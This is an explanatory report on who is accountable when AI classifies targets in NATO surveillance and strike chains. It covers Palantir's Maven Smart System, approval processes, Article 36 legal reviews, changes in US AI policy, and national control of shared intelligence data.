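# Accountability for AI target classification in allied intelligence and surveillance systems

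## How allied surveillance systems use AI to classify targets

NATO's 32 member countries use drones, satellites, radars and intercepted radio traffic to watch the alliance's borders and the Russian forces beyond them. Armed forces call this work intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting and interpreting information about an area or an adversary. The sensors collect far more than analysts can look at, so armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort it. A program finds an object in a picture and labels it, for example as a "rocket launcher". This is called classification, and in a war it may be the first step towards an attack.

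Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. A single army can usually assign this duty through its chain of command, but an alliance has a harder time because the parts of the system have different owners. In a hypothetical case, country A flies a surveillance drone, and software supplied by a company in country B classifies what the drone films. Officers in a NATO headquarters in country C propose one of the classified objects as a target, and an aircraft from country D destroys it.

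### From drone image to strike

A's drone is filming a road, and a lorry stands next to a barn. The software first detects the lorry by separating it from the background, and B's program then classifies it. The program has learned from a large set of labelled pictures which patterns go with which label. It returns "rocket launcher", normally with a score for the strength of the match. No person need have looked at the image up to this point.

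To identify whose launcher this is, and perhaps whether it is the one that fired last night, an analyst compares the image with radar tracks, intercepts and the known positions of friendly units. Software helps by putting all of these on one map. Officers in C may then propose the launcher as a target. Before the proposal goes further, staff carry out target validation, which means confirming that the target meets the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how the military may use force). In law, the launcher must be a military objective, which requires that it contribute effectively to military action and that attacking it offer a definite military advantage. The label "rocket launcher" is not enough to establish this, because it would also be correct for a launcher in a museum.

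The decision then goes to whoever holds target engagement authority, the power to order action against this target. If that person approves, D's crew flies the strike.

AI can be used again near the end of this chain. *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал summarising reporting by The Times, describes NATO software that uses computer vision to mark possible targets on operators' screens. The software then compares the nearest available forces, the time to impact and the fuel they would need, and suggests courses of action. The commander may therefore receive both the target label and the response options from the same software.

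The steps are much the same for incoming drones, but there is far less time to complete them. Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* (2026) covers Baltic Trust, a trial that brought 650 people from 24 nations to Latvia in August 2026. The linked equipment in the trial had to detect the target, identify it as a threat and track it precisely enough to give an interceptor a firing solution.

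### Decision support and autonomous classification

NATO officials describe their targeting AI as decision support. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person is meant to make. The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The four-country system does not meet that definition because a person orders the strike. In TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, US Army Major Ben Schiff described the drones that NATO plans for its eastern border as flown by software, with a human operator deciding whether they attack. If they work that way, they are not autonomous weapons under the directive either.

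This distinction is real, but it overlooks the fact that the person who orders the strike may never see the picture. Suppose A's drone sends only a label and a set of coordinates, and the headquarters in C passes both along. The classification is then autonomous in the sense that nobody reviewed it before it was passed on. The officer with engagement authority decides whether to attack a rocket launcher at those coordinates, but only the software has assessed whether one is there.

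Allied systems do seem to be moving towards direct communication between machines. "The machine has to talk straight to another machine," Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI work in the NATO team responsible for the software, said in AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, adding that people can get involved only when they have to. He was talking about synchronising forces on land, and his remark shouldn't be read as a plan to drop human review of targets. Still, when a target label passes directly from one machine to another, nobody checks it on the way.

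The volume of targets has the same effect. DeCamp (2026), in *US Army Building "Autonomous Kill Webs" On Russia's Doorstep*, quotes Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the US Army's long-range fires headquarters in Europe, as saying that his side would have to handle 1,500 targets a day in a war with Russia. That is one every 58 seconds. Ten officers sharing the approvals around the clock would have under ten minutes for each. Carpenter concludes that no number of analysts could keep up without AI, and he has a point, since nobody would look at most of the images without machine sorting. But at that rate, it is unlikely that each approval would include a fresh look at the evidence.

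### Who commands and who owns the equipment

The North Atlantic Council is NATO's highest political body. All 32 member governments sit on it and decide by consensus, and it approves the rules of engagement for NATO operations. Under the Council, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) directs operations. NATO (2026) lists General Alexus Grynkewich as SACEUR. He is an American, as SACEURs always are, and also commands US forces in Europe. He leads Allied Command Operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, near Mons in Belgium. Below SHAPE, three joint force commands, at Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in the United States, would run a campaign from day to day. A separate body, Allied Command Transformation, develops and tests new methods.

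None of these headquarters has its own army. Countries assign forces to a NATO commander for particular tasks but keep full command of them, so D's pilot still belongs to D's air force while flying a NATO mission.

Ownership of sensors is more mixed. NATO owns a fleet of AWACS radar aircraft and a few large surveillance drones that fly from Sicily, but most other sensors belong to member countries. Some programmes combine the two. NATO's space surveillance scheme, which the alliance's technology agency NCIA declared initially operational in December 2025, pools satellite data from member countries and commercial firms. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice* argues that the alliance has enough sensors and that its problems are "speed, integration, and trust", because data sits in separate national systems and countries share it selectively. If that is right, the software that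 joins the data together matters more than any one drone. The ownership of that software is also harder to determine.

### Maven Smart System NATO

In the headquarters in C, that software would probably be Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring machine learning into military work. NATO finalised its purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO did not hold a competition for the contract. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) quotes a SHAPE representative as saying that Maven was already in use across nine NATO countries.

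Targeting is one of the system's main functions, which NCIA lists as "intelligence fusion and targeting", awareness of the battlefield, planning and faster decisions. Lubecke told AFCEA that the system combines data from NATO's joint targeting system, its intelligence software and its operations centre. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) covers a speech by Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven. David said his team had connected 15 systems in under a year and was working towards a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain".

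Staff first used the software in an exercise in May 2025, and more than 100 people trained on it in Norway that August, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). By March 2026, SHAPE and Brunssum had the software and Norfolk was due to receive it within weeks. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said at the time, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

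On 22 June 2026, the system reached "full technical operational capability" and received security clearance to run on NATO's classified network, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, omits the word "technical", while Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), published in November, refers to initial operating capability. The most plausible reading comes from a Bulgarian report, *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, which says that NATO is now allowed to use the software for real missions but has not yet connected every data feed or trained staff everywhere. David told Forces News that month that senior commanders supported him and that the resistance came from officers of his own rank, who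 would rather keep using PowerPoint. Even so, he puts the number of users above 10,000.

NATO has published very little on how well the system classifies targets. The only test functions SHAPE mentions, from an exercise in spring 2026, are "automated scripting and opposition forces responses", which are tools for running an exercise rather than for classifying targets.

The best-known combat use is by US forces. DeCamp cites an analysis in War on the Rocks that says they used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. This is good evidence that the platform can produce targets in bulk, but it does not show how many of them were classified correctly.

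Member countries also buy Maven for themselves. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026. Germany and France have not adopted Maven in their own forces, amid a wider dispute over dependence on Palantir. In the invented case, A's analysts and C's headquarters might run the same product under different owners, or two products that need a third piece of software to connect them.

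### The Eastern Flank network and the trials in Latvia

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative focuses on that connecting software. It is a plan to defend the border with Russia and Belarus using linked sensors, drones and long-range weapons. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, it grew out of work by US Army Europe and Africa and NATO's land command. US Army Europe and Africa is a national headquarters outside NATO's chain of command, and its engineers built the data network on which the plan depends. The first step in establishing who is accountable for that network is to determine which of the two organisations owns it.

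Allied forces first used the network in June 2026, at a four-day event in Wiesbaden. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that within a week engineers had sent Lithuanian radar data to devices that Finnish platoon leaders would use in the field. Participants compared the older method to a telephone switchboard, with a separate connection for every pair of systems, and the new one to a radio channel that anyone with access can tune in to. A later experiment in Romania merged three radars from different makers into one national air picture without modifying any of them, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*. Each country is supposed to keep ownership and control of its data.

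The network has so far been used more to share data than to make decisions, but its builders want to extend its role. Brigadier Chris Gent, a NATO staff officer, said in a May 2026 interview that the aim was to hold a test before the end of the year in which one country fires at a target detected by another country's sensor, and that language models were being added to the system (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*). Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, expects units on the eastern flank to have a multinational chain of this kind against drone swarms in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*.

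He was speaking at NATO FUSE, the closing event of two weeks of trials in Latvia in October 2026. The trials included Next Generation Targeting, a project of Allied Command Transformation. The Latvian Ministry of Defence, in *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026), described it as tests for developing deep-strike capability, meaning attacks far behind the front. Next Generation Targeting is an experiment, and NATO has not committed to buying anything.

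The main goal of Next Generation Targeting is to cut the time from information to decision by more than half, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026). On its project page, the command also promises a system that can reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000, with human judgment as the ultimate authority.

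If software does the filtering, the human authority covers only the 1,000 that come through, and a real launcher wrongly labelled among the other 9,000 may never reach a person. According to the project page, the project will also feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and "legal thresholds" to an "automated targeting system". This would take AI well beyond labelling and into target validation. The page also says the project can let smaller staffs validate more targets. It is not obvious how having fewer people check more proposals fits with the promise about human judgment. NATO says it is still assessing the findings from Latvia.

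### What NATO has published about the AI models

SHAPE and NCIA have said hardly anything about which AI models MSS NATO uses. SHAPE says that the system supports any AI model and gives two suppliers as examples, Mistral AI of France and Meta of the United States. Both are best known for language models, which summarise reports and answer questions, although Meta also releases models that analyse images. SHAPE does not specify which of their models it uses, or for what. In announcing the purchase, NCIA mentioned only applications ranging "from large language models (LLMs) to generative and machine learning". David has said that firms from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom have tools inside the platform.

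None of these statements identifies the program that labels an object in a drone image "rocket launcher", or gives its error rate, its training images, or how well it handles snow, camouflage or decoys. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the weak spots would exploit them. But because the platform is open, the classifier could come from Palantir, another company or a member country, and could change from one month to the next. Outsiders cannot currently tell which classifier is in use. NATO has not said publicly whether the officer in C can tell, which is a more important question.

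### Three questions about one lorry

Suppose the lorry by the barn was carrying irrigation pipes. D's aircraft has destroyed it and killed the driver.

The officer with engagement authority approved the strike. Earlier, someone had approved the classifier for use, someone had decided that its labels could be passed on without review, and the Council had approved the rules of engagement. Although each authorised a part, perhaps none of them authorised an attack on a farm lorry.

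D dropped the bomb based on information it could not check. A supplied an accurate picture, B's company sold a product with an error rate that may or may not be known, and the officers in C trusted that product. Each of the four can blame another with some justification, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable.

The arrangement also raises the question of who keeps control. A may want to stop its images from being used in strikes it would not have approved. D may want to refuse a target when it cannot see the evidence behind it. NATO may want to correct the classifier the next morning but find that only the company in B can do so.

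## Approving an AI system for allied use

B's classifier needs four separate approvals before it labels objects for an allied headquarters. Lawyers in the country that acquires it should decide whether its use would be lawful, and testers should measure how well it performs. A security board decides whether it may run on a classified network, and the NATO command that will use it decides whether it meets the command's requirements. NATO's published AI strategies do not make any one person responsible for checking that all four approvals have taken place. It is also easy to mistake one approval for another. Clearance for secret networks, for example, does not show whether the software can tell a rocket launcher from a lorry full of irrigation pipes.

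### NATO's six principles

NATO allies have agreed to judge military AI against six Principles of Responsible Use, which NATO adopted in its first AI strategy in October 2021. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability (which includes being able to switch off a misbehaving system) and bias mitigation. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six. The principles are a political commitment that no court enforces, and they leave existing legal duties unchanged.

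The 2021 strategy's accountability principle requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". It does not specify who is responsible, so A, D and the headquarters in C could each name an officer for their own part while leaving nobody responsible for the label. Anyone setting up such a system therefore has to name a person for every decision, including the decision to trust the classifier's output.

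Allies also use different terms for what they expect of people. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, contrasts NATO's "judgment and care" with the UK's "appropriate human oversight", which wider UK policy expands into "meaningful human control". A system approved under one of these terms doesn't automatically satisfy another.

The traceability principle requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms at either a NATO and/or national level". After the strike on the farm lorry, this ought to mean that an investigator can trace the label, its score, the image and the exact version of the model used, but the strategy lists none of these records. The wording "NATO and/or national" also leaves open who does the checking, so A and NATO can each assume that the other tested the classifier.

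Reliability requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within those uses throughout the system's life. If A approved the classifier for counting vehicles near the border in summer, using the same labels to propose targets in January is a different use that the earlier tests do not cover.

In 2021 NATO also promised to assess the risks of AI systems before deploying them. The 2024 revision added a plan for testing and validation across the alliance, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. It also conceded, nearly three years after the allies had committed themselves to testing, that NATO needed to better understand which testers and certification bodies exist and how mature they are.

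### The Data and AI Review Board

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board writes toolkits, shares good practice and develops a certification standard for responsible AI. Each member country nominates one expert to the board. NATO's description of the board does not give it the power to examine systems and reject them. Project leaders inside NATO periodically assess their own projects against the six principles, and NATO bodies are supposed to comply with the certification standard once it exists. Member countries may choose to use the same material.

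The board therefore cannot block a national system. If A buys B's classifier for its own drones, nothing in the board's published terms obliges A to mention the purchase. If a NATO headquarters buys it, the standard could apply, but as a process standard it would cover how a team develops and manages the software, and a well-managed project can still produce wrong labels. NATO also instructs the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

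This weak design is defensible. Governments are unlikely to give a 32-member committee a veto over their intelligence software, and a forum that spreads good test methods may achieve more than a regulator that its members ignore. But it would be a mistake to cite the board's existence as a safeguard for any particular system.

The board's output is harder to judge. In February 2023, NATO announced that it had started work on the certification standard and hoped to finish by the end of the year. The 2024 strategy still listed a "growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" as a goal, which suggests that the set was incomplete. SHAPE's 2026 announcement about MSS NATO mentions neither a certificate nor a self-assessment, so anyone assessing the system should ask for both.

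### The legal review of new weapons

Of the four approvals, only the legal review is specifically required by a treaty. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review and need not publish the result or show it to an ally. No international body checks it.

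Not every ally has this duty. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules. NATO cannot join because it is not a state, so buying MSS NATO created no Article 36 duty for the alliance itself. The duty falls on the member states that have joined, and it is debatable whether a state "acquires" or "adopts" software that its officers only use in a NATO headquarters.

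A legal reviewer assessing a new rifle looks mainly at the injuries it causes and whether soldiers can aim it at a lawful target. For a classifier, the reviewer would have to ask whether attacks that rely on its labels could distinguish military objectives from civilian objects in the conditions where the armed forces expect to use it. No lawyer can answer that without test results for the expected sensor, terrain and weather, so a legal review done before those tests has little value.

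### Does Article 36 cover software that only classifies?

Lawyers disagree about this, and the debate is fairly young. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that international talks have covered autonomous weapons for years, while decision-support systems have only recently drawn much attention. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) discusses AI for military decision-making alongside autonomous weapons.

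The argument against requiring a weapons review for a classifier is that it is not a weapon, because it does no damage itself. Armies do not submit binoculars, maps or weather forecasts for weapons review, though all of them affect where bombs fall. If any software that informs an attack is a means of warfare, it is hard to see where the category ends, and the few military lawyers available would soon have to review software as ordinary as spreadsheets. The law also regulates the person who uses the software, since whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. On this view, a wrong label is a case of bad intelligence, which commanders have always had to deal with.

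Supporters of review reply that the treaty covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, and that those words would add little if Article 36 applied only to munitions. They also argue that the software, unlike binoculars, can report that an object is a rocket launcher. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. But it says this requires updating the definition of an autonomous weapon, which suggests that the current definition doesn't clearly cover such software. The software it describes also does much more than label objects.

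Comparing the classifier to binoculars works well if an analyst looks at the image before anyone proposes the target, but not if the classification is autonomous, because the officer who must verify the target then has only the label. A sensible rule would be to review the classifier together with the procedure for using it, and to treat permission to pass on unreviewed labels as a new method of warfare.

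Such a rule would be easy to miss because a headquarters can stop reviewing labels by changing a setting. That requires no purchase, so no procurement office would notice that a review was due. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem with weapons, some of which can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

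British policy avoids much of the dispute over whether a classifier counts as a weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's main AI policy, *JSP 936* (2024), sets rules for governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life. According to *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the policy applies to digital systems as well as robotic and autonomous ones. A British classifier must therefore meet these rules either way. They don't replace Article 36, because a ministry can change its own policy but not a treaty. Still, other allies would do well to copy the approach, since the checks don't depend on settling the definition first.

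The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is narrower. As the Department of War summarises it, the directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It would cover labelling software inside a missile, but probably not the same software on an unarmed surveillance drone.

Civilian law does not fill the gap, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes matters of national defence. But if B's company also sells its classifier to a civilian coastguard in the EU, the product no longer serves exclusively exempt purposes. The Act may then oblige the company to document the product for the coastguard, and A can ask for the same documents.

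### What the accreditation of MSS NATO covers

The alliance has announced two of the four approvals for MSS NATO: acceptance and security accreditation. According to SHAPE, NCIA's acting chief operating officer wrote to SHAPE's vice chief of staff on 26 June 2026 that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations. The NATO Security Accreditation Board separately cleared the system for the classified network.

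The letter means that the agency that bought the system told the customer that the system met the customer's requirements. Its value as evidence depends on those requirements, which NATO has not published. The letter is evidence about accuracy if they included a maximum rate of wrong labels, but not if they only covered connecting command systems and supporting enough users.

Security accreditation is meant to protect the network and the information on it, so even systems that have nothing to do with targets need it. NCIA's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery* (2026) reports that in February 2026 NATO renewed the accreditation of a cloud environment in which its staff develop software, because the environment still complied with NATO's security standards.

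Colonel David of Task Force Maven described the accreditation as "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". That is presumably correct about permission to run the software, but SHAPE's announcement does not show that anyone has approved the system's target labels for use in missions. The announcement refers to extensive testing over the previous year but gives no accuracy results and does not mention a legal review. NATO does not appear to have published a separate review of the system's accuracy or legality, though it may hold classified ones.

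Because the platform accepts new models, even a thorough approval in June would reveal little about a classifier that someone connected in November.

### The change in American policy

These gaps would matter less if allies could rely on American approval of American software, as they largely did until recently. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO's principles closely resemble them. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) writes that Europeans assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with these shared principles.

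In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office down a level, and it now reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. An awkwardly worded sentence about eliminating "blockers" mentions testing and certification alongside contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

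The strategy also redefines "Responsible AI". The section under that heading rules out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses, and it orders the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The section does not mention traceability, reliability or accountability.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump followed with a memorandum that replaced a Biden-era one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable and to operate within the law, and gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. On testing, however, the memorandum is closer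 to NATO's principles than EPIC's title suggests.

The memorandum's accountability section, however, covers only commanders' continuing accountability for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. It does not cover the death of a lorry driver in another country because of a wrong label. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon until early September to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

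The White House argues that earlier administrations held up adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used military AI with little regard for human oversight. It says that AI can reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise, and that accountability comes from an unbroken chain of command. In June, Bloomberg reported that a revised American targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. There is also a serious argument for the contract clause, since it is not obvious that a software company should decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out.

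This defence is partly persuasive. Neither document sets aside the law of war, and slow approval does harm if the older method misidentifies more lorries. But the defence depends on people carrying out the tests and acting on the results, and the evidence that they do is weak. The GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and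 that 29 of 64 planned measures were still incomplete in April.

The sample was small, at ten projects out of 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Some of the neglect began before Trump took office. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and started again in August 2025.

ICDS overstates a little when it writes that the United States "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy, because the presidential memorandum sets requirements for testing. Congress may also add its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a bill that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. For now, an ally that buys an American classifier should ask to see the test results rather than treat Pentagon approval as proof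 that the classifier meets the NATO principles.

### The approval file for B's classifier

Suppose A wants to connect B's classifier to the network that feeds the headquarters in C. NATO's published strategies do not set out a complete approval file, but one that an outsider could check would contain at least the following:

- A description of the approved use, covering the sensor, labels, terrain, season and altitude. It should state whether labels may leave A's system before a person has looked at the image, and whether a headquarters may propose targets from them.
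- A test report by someone other than B's company, based on images from A's own drones. It needs a result for each label, because one overall figure can hide a bad one, and the test images should include decoys and vehicles that resemble launchers.
- A's legal review under Article 36, or a signed explanation of why A thinks it doesn't need one. D should carry out its own review or adopt A's in writing, since D's crew will be acting on the label. If A has to keep the review secret, D still needs its conclusions and any conditions.
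- The security accreditation, with a list of the components it covers.
- The NATO command's acceptance letter, with the requirements attached.
- The risk assessment that NATO promised in 2021 and the project's self-assessment against the six principles.
- The names of the officer who accepted the remaining error rate, the officer who can switch the classifier off and the office that keeps the records.

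The file applies to one version of the model and should identify it exactly. An update can improve the average result while making one label worse. If B's company retrains the model on more pictures of camouflaged launchers, the model will probably find more launchers, but it may also start reporting launchers in farmyards where there are none. A should keep a set of test images that the company has never seen, run every new version on them and compare the results with the old version's, label by label. The old version stays in service until a named officer signs for the new one. This is possible only if A controls when updates arrive.

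An update that adds a label or sensor needs a new legal review, but a fix to the map display does not. A new review is also needed if more objects are wrongly labelled as launchers or if someone decides to stop reviewing images. War would make this harder, because an enemy may introduce a new decoy and the company may have a fix a day later. A could then approve the new version for only a few days, on condition that an analyst checks the image behind every label and that D knows the tests are unfinished.

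## Keeping national control of data and software

Many software contracts let the supplier decide when updates arrive, which would undermine A's plan to test each new version of B's classifier before using it. European politicians usually discuss this problem as one of "sovereignty", a term that covers five things a country can control or lose separately.

| What A wants to control | How A can keep it | How a loss would show |
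|---|---|---|
| Its raw images and intercepts | Servers at home, encryption keys that A holds, a contract that bans copying and training | Unknown accounts in the access log, or an ally's report with details that only A's images contained |
| Who sees the results | Release labels that network gateways enforce | A report turns up in a country that is not on the release list |
| The model and its updates | A copy of the model on A's own servers and a right to refuse updates | The model file changes without an order, or the same test images get new labels |
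| The computers and the staff who run them | Government hardware and cleared government staff | Nobody on duty can restart the system without ringing the company |
| Operation after a supplier or ally withdraws | A permanent licence, export approvals obtained in advance, a second system | A planned disconnection stops the work |

### Attaching a release label to an image

A release label is a short block of text that stays with a file and lists the file's classification and who may have it. Two NATO standardisation agreements (STANAGs) cover these labels. STANAG 4774 sets the label's format so that a computer in one country can read a label written in another. STANAG 4778 covers binding, which is how the label stays attached to the data.

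Suppose A is willing to give its picture of the lorry to C and D but to nobody else. With a cryptographic binding, the process runs roughly like this:

1. A's software writes the label, which contains the security policy that applies, the classification (say, SECRET) and the release list, "C, D".
2. It computes a hash of the image. A hash is a number of fixed length, often 256 bits, that comes out completely different if anyone alters a single pixel. It computes another hash for the label.
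3. It signs the two hashes together with A's private key, which gives a signature *s* = Sign(H(image), H(label)). Only the holder of A's private key can produce *s*, but anyone with A's public key can check it.
4. It sends the image, the label and the signature, either in one file or as separate files that refer to each other.
5. A gateway at the edge of the receiving network recomputes both hashes and checks them against the signature. If someone has altered the image or swapped in a laxer label, the check fails and the gateway blocks the file.
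6. If the check succeeds, the gateway compares the release list with the destination and lets the file through or refuses it.

STANAG 4778 also permits bindings without a signature, which anyone with access to the file can change. A product that "supports" the standards may use either kind, so a buyer should ask which. A signature does not hide the image, so A must also encrypt it to control who can see it. A can keep the key on its own server and release it only to accounts that satisfy the label. A then has a record of everyone who opened the file, and can stop releasing the key.

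The labels have to fit the organisation that uses them. The headquarters in C is a NATO body with staff from many countries, so a label that releases an image to country C does not cover the Italian or Canadian officers who work there. Combining sources also limits who can see the result. If staff merge A's picture, releasable to C and D, with an intercept that another ally has released only to C, the merged report can go only to C, and D's crew would fly the strike without the report that justified it.

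### What a label cannot do

These controls work on files. An analyst who has read the report can repeat it by telephone or type the coordinates into another system without any gateway detecting it. The deterrents are military discipline, the threat of prosecution and the knowledge that A may stop sharing.

Data is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. During training, each image slightly changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Deleting the image from the server does not reverse those changes, and the finished model contains no labelled copy of the image to delete. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without A's images, which the company can do only if it kept a list of the images used for each version. Machine unlearning methods are quicker and try to remove the influence of particular images from a finished model, but it is difficult to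 prove that they have worked.

A release list controls who may have an image but not whether they may train a classifier on it, so A needs to put a ban on training in a contract before it sends the first image. Under a total ban, though, a classifier will probably make more mistakes in A's forests and winters because it has never trained on images of them.

### Sharing results without sharing images

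A can avoid much of this by never sending the raw images. The simplest arrangement is to run B's classifier on A's servers and send only the label, score, time and coordinates. Alternatively, the headquarters can query A's server, for example to check whether any rocket launchers were detected within five kilometres of a point in the last hour. The server searches the images locally and returns an answer, and A can log or refuse every query.

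Countries can even train a model together this way, using federated learning. Each country receives the same starting model, trains it on its own images and sends only the new weights to a central server, which averages them. Each country's weights count in proportion to the number of images it used. If country *k* used *n_k* of the *n* images and produced weights *w_k*, the new model is *w* = Σ (*n_k*/*n*) *w_k*. The weights from a country that supplies 90,000 of 100,000 images therefore count for 90% of the average, and images of a small ally's snowy border may barely affect the model. The weights can also reveal the images used in training. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable training pictures from such updates in the laboratory. Adding random noise to the weights reduces this leak but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

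Sharing only results loses useful information, a drawback armed forces have known about since the 1990s. *NATO’s digital arsenal*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, gives the example of Link 16, NATO's standard for exchanging battlefield data. Computers of that period could not handle raw radar data, so each radar turns its echoes into confirmed targets before sharing them. It discards uncertain echoes as clutter, although two radars that each picked up a faint echo of the same drone might have detected it by combining their data. The same would apply to a classifier that only passes on labels above a certain score, and the officer in C would again have only the label to go on.

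A compromise is to share only part of an image. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads Allied Command Transformation, has suggested that AI could pick out the information an ally needs and mask the rest before sending it. This would help a country that wants to hide how sharp its cameras are. But someone would then have to check the masking software as carefully as the classifier, because the masking might remove the irrigation pipes.

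The larger design question is whether NATO should connect national systems or build a common one. The Atlantic Council thinks shared cloud infrastructure suits an alliance of separate states, because allies could exchange intelligence and still own their data. Fiott and Calcara (2025) also recommend a federated network of several clouds. Tom Goffus, a senior NATO official, told Defense One (2025) that he wanted something brand-new instead of a "federated system of systems", because many existing federated systems are proprietary and so have trouble exchanging data. He wants governments to define the new system, own it and control access to it, even if companies build it. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a common layer owned by governments could still leave the images on national servers, and a federation whose connectors belong to one company would give its members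 little control.

### The price of tight rules

Vandier made his remark about masking at a press briefing in Brussels on 25 November 2026. The fullest account is an AFP report on Boursorama, *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*. He warns that if the allies behave like old nags and slow everything down, they will certainly lose the war. He also says NATO will need commercial clouds, since there is no AI without a cloud, and that with suppliers such as Microsoft, Oracle and Google "the big problem is confidentiality". *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*, an account of the same briefing in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, adds his view that the alliance already has the technology but cannot share classified data at scale.

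Neither account reports Vandier naming a security rule that he would abolish, and his warning about slowness concerned the race to develop AI. He also had a project to promote. La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026) reports that on the same day he presented the 32 allies with a plan for a combat cloud that is supposed to be operational in 2027.

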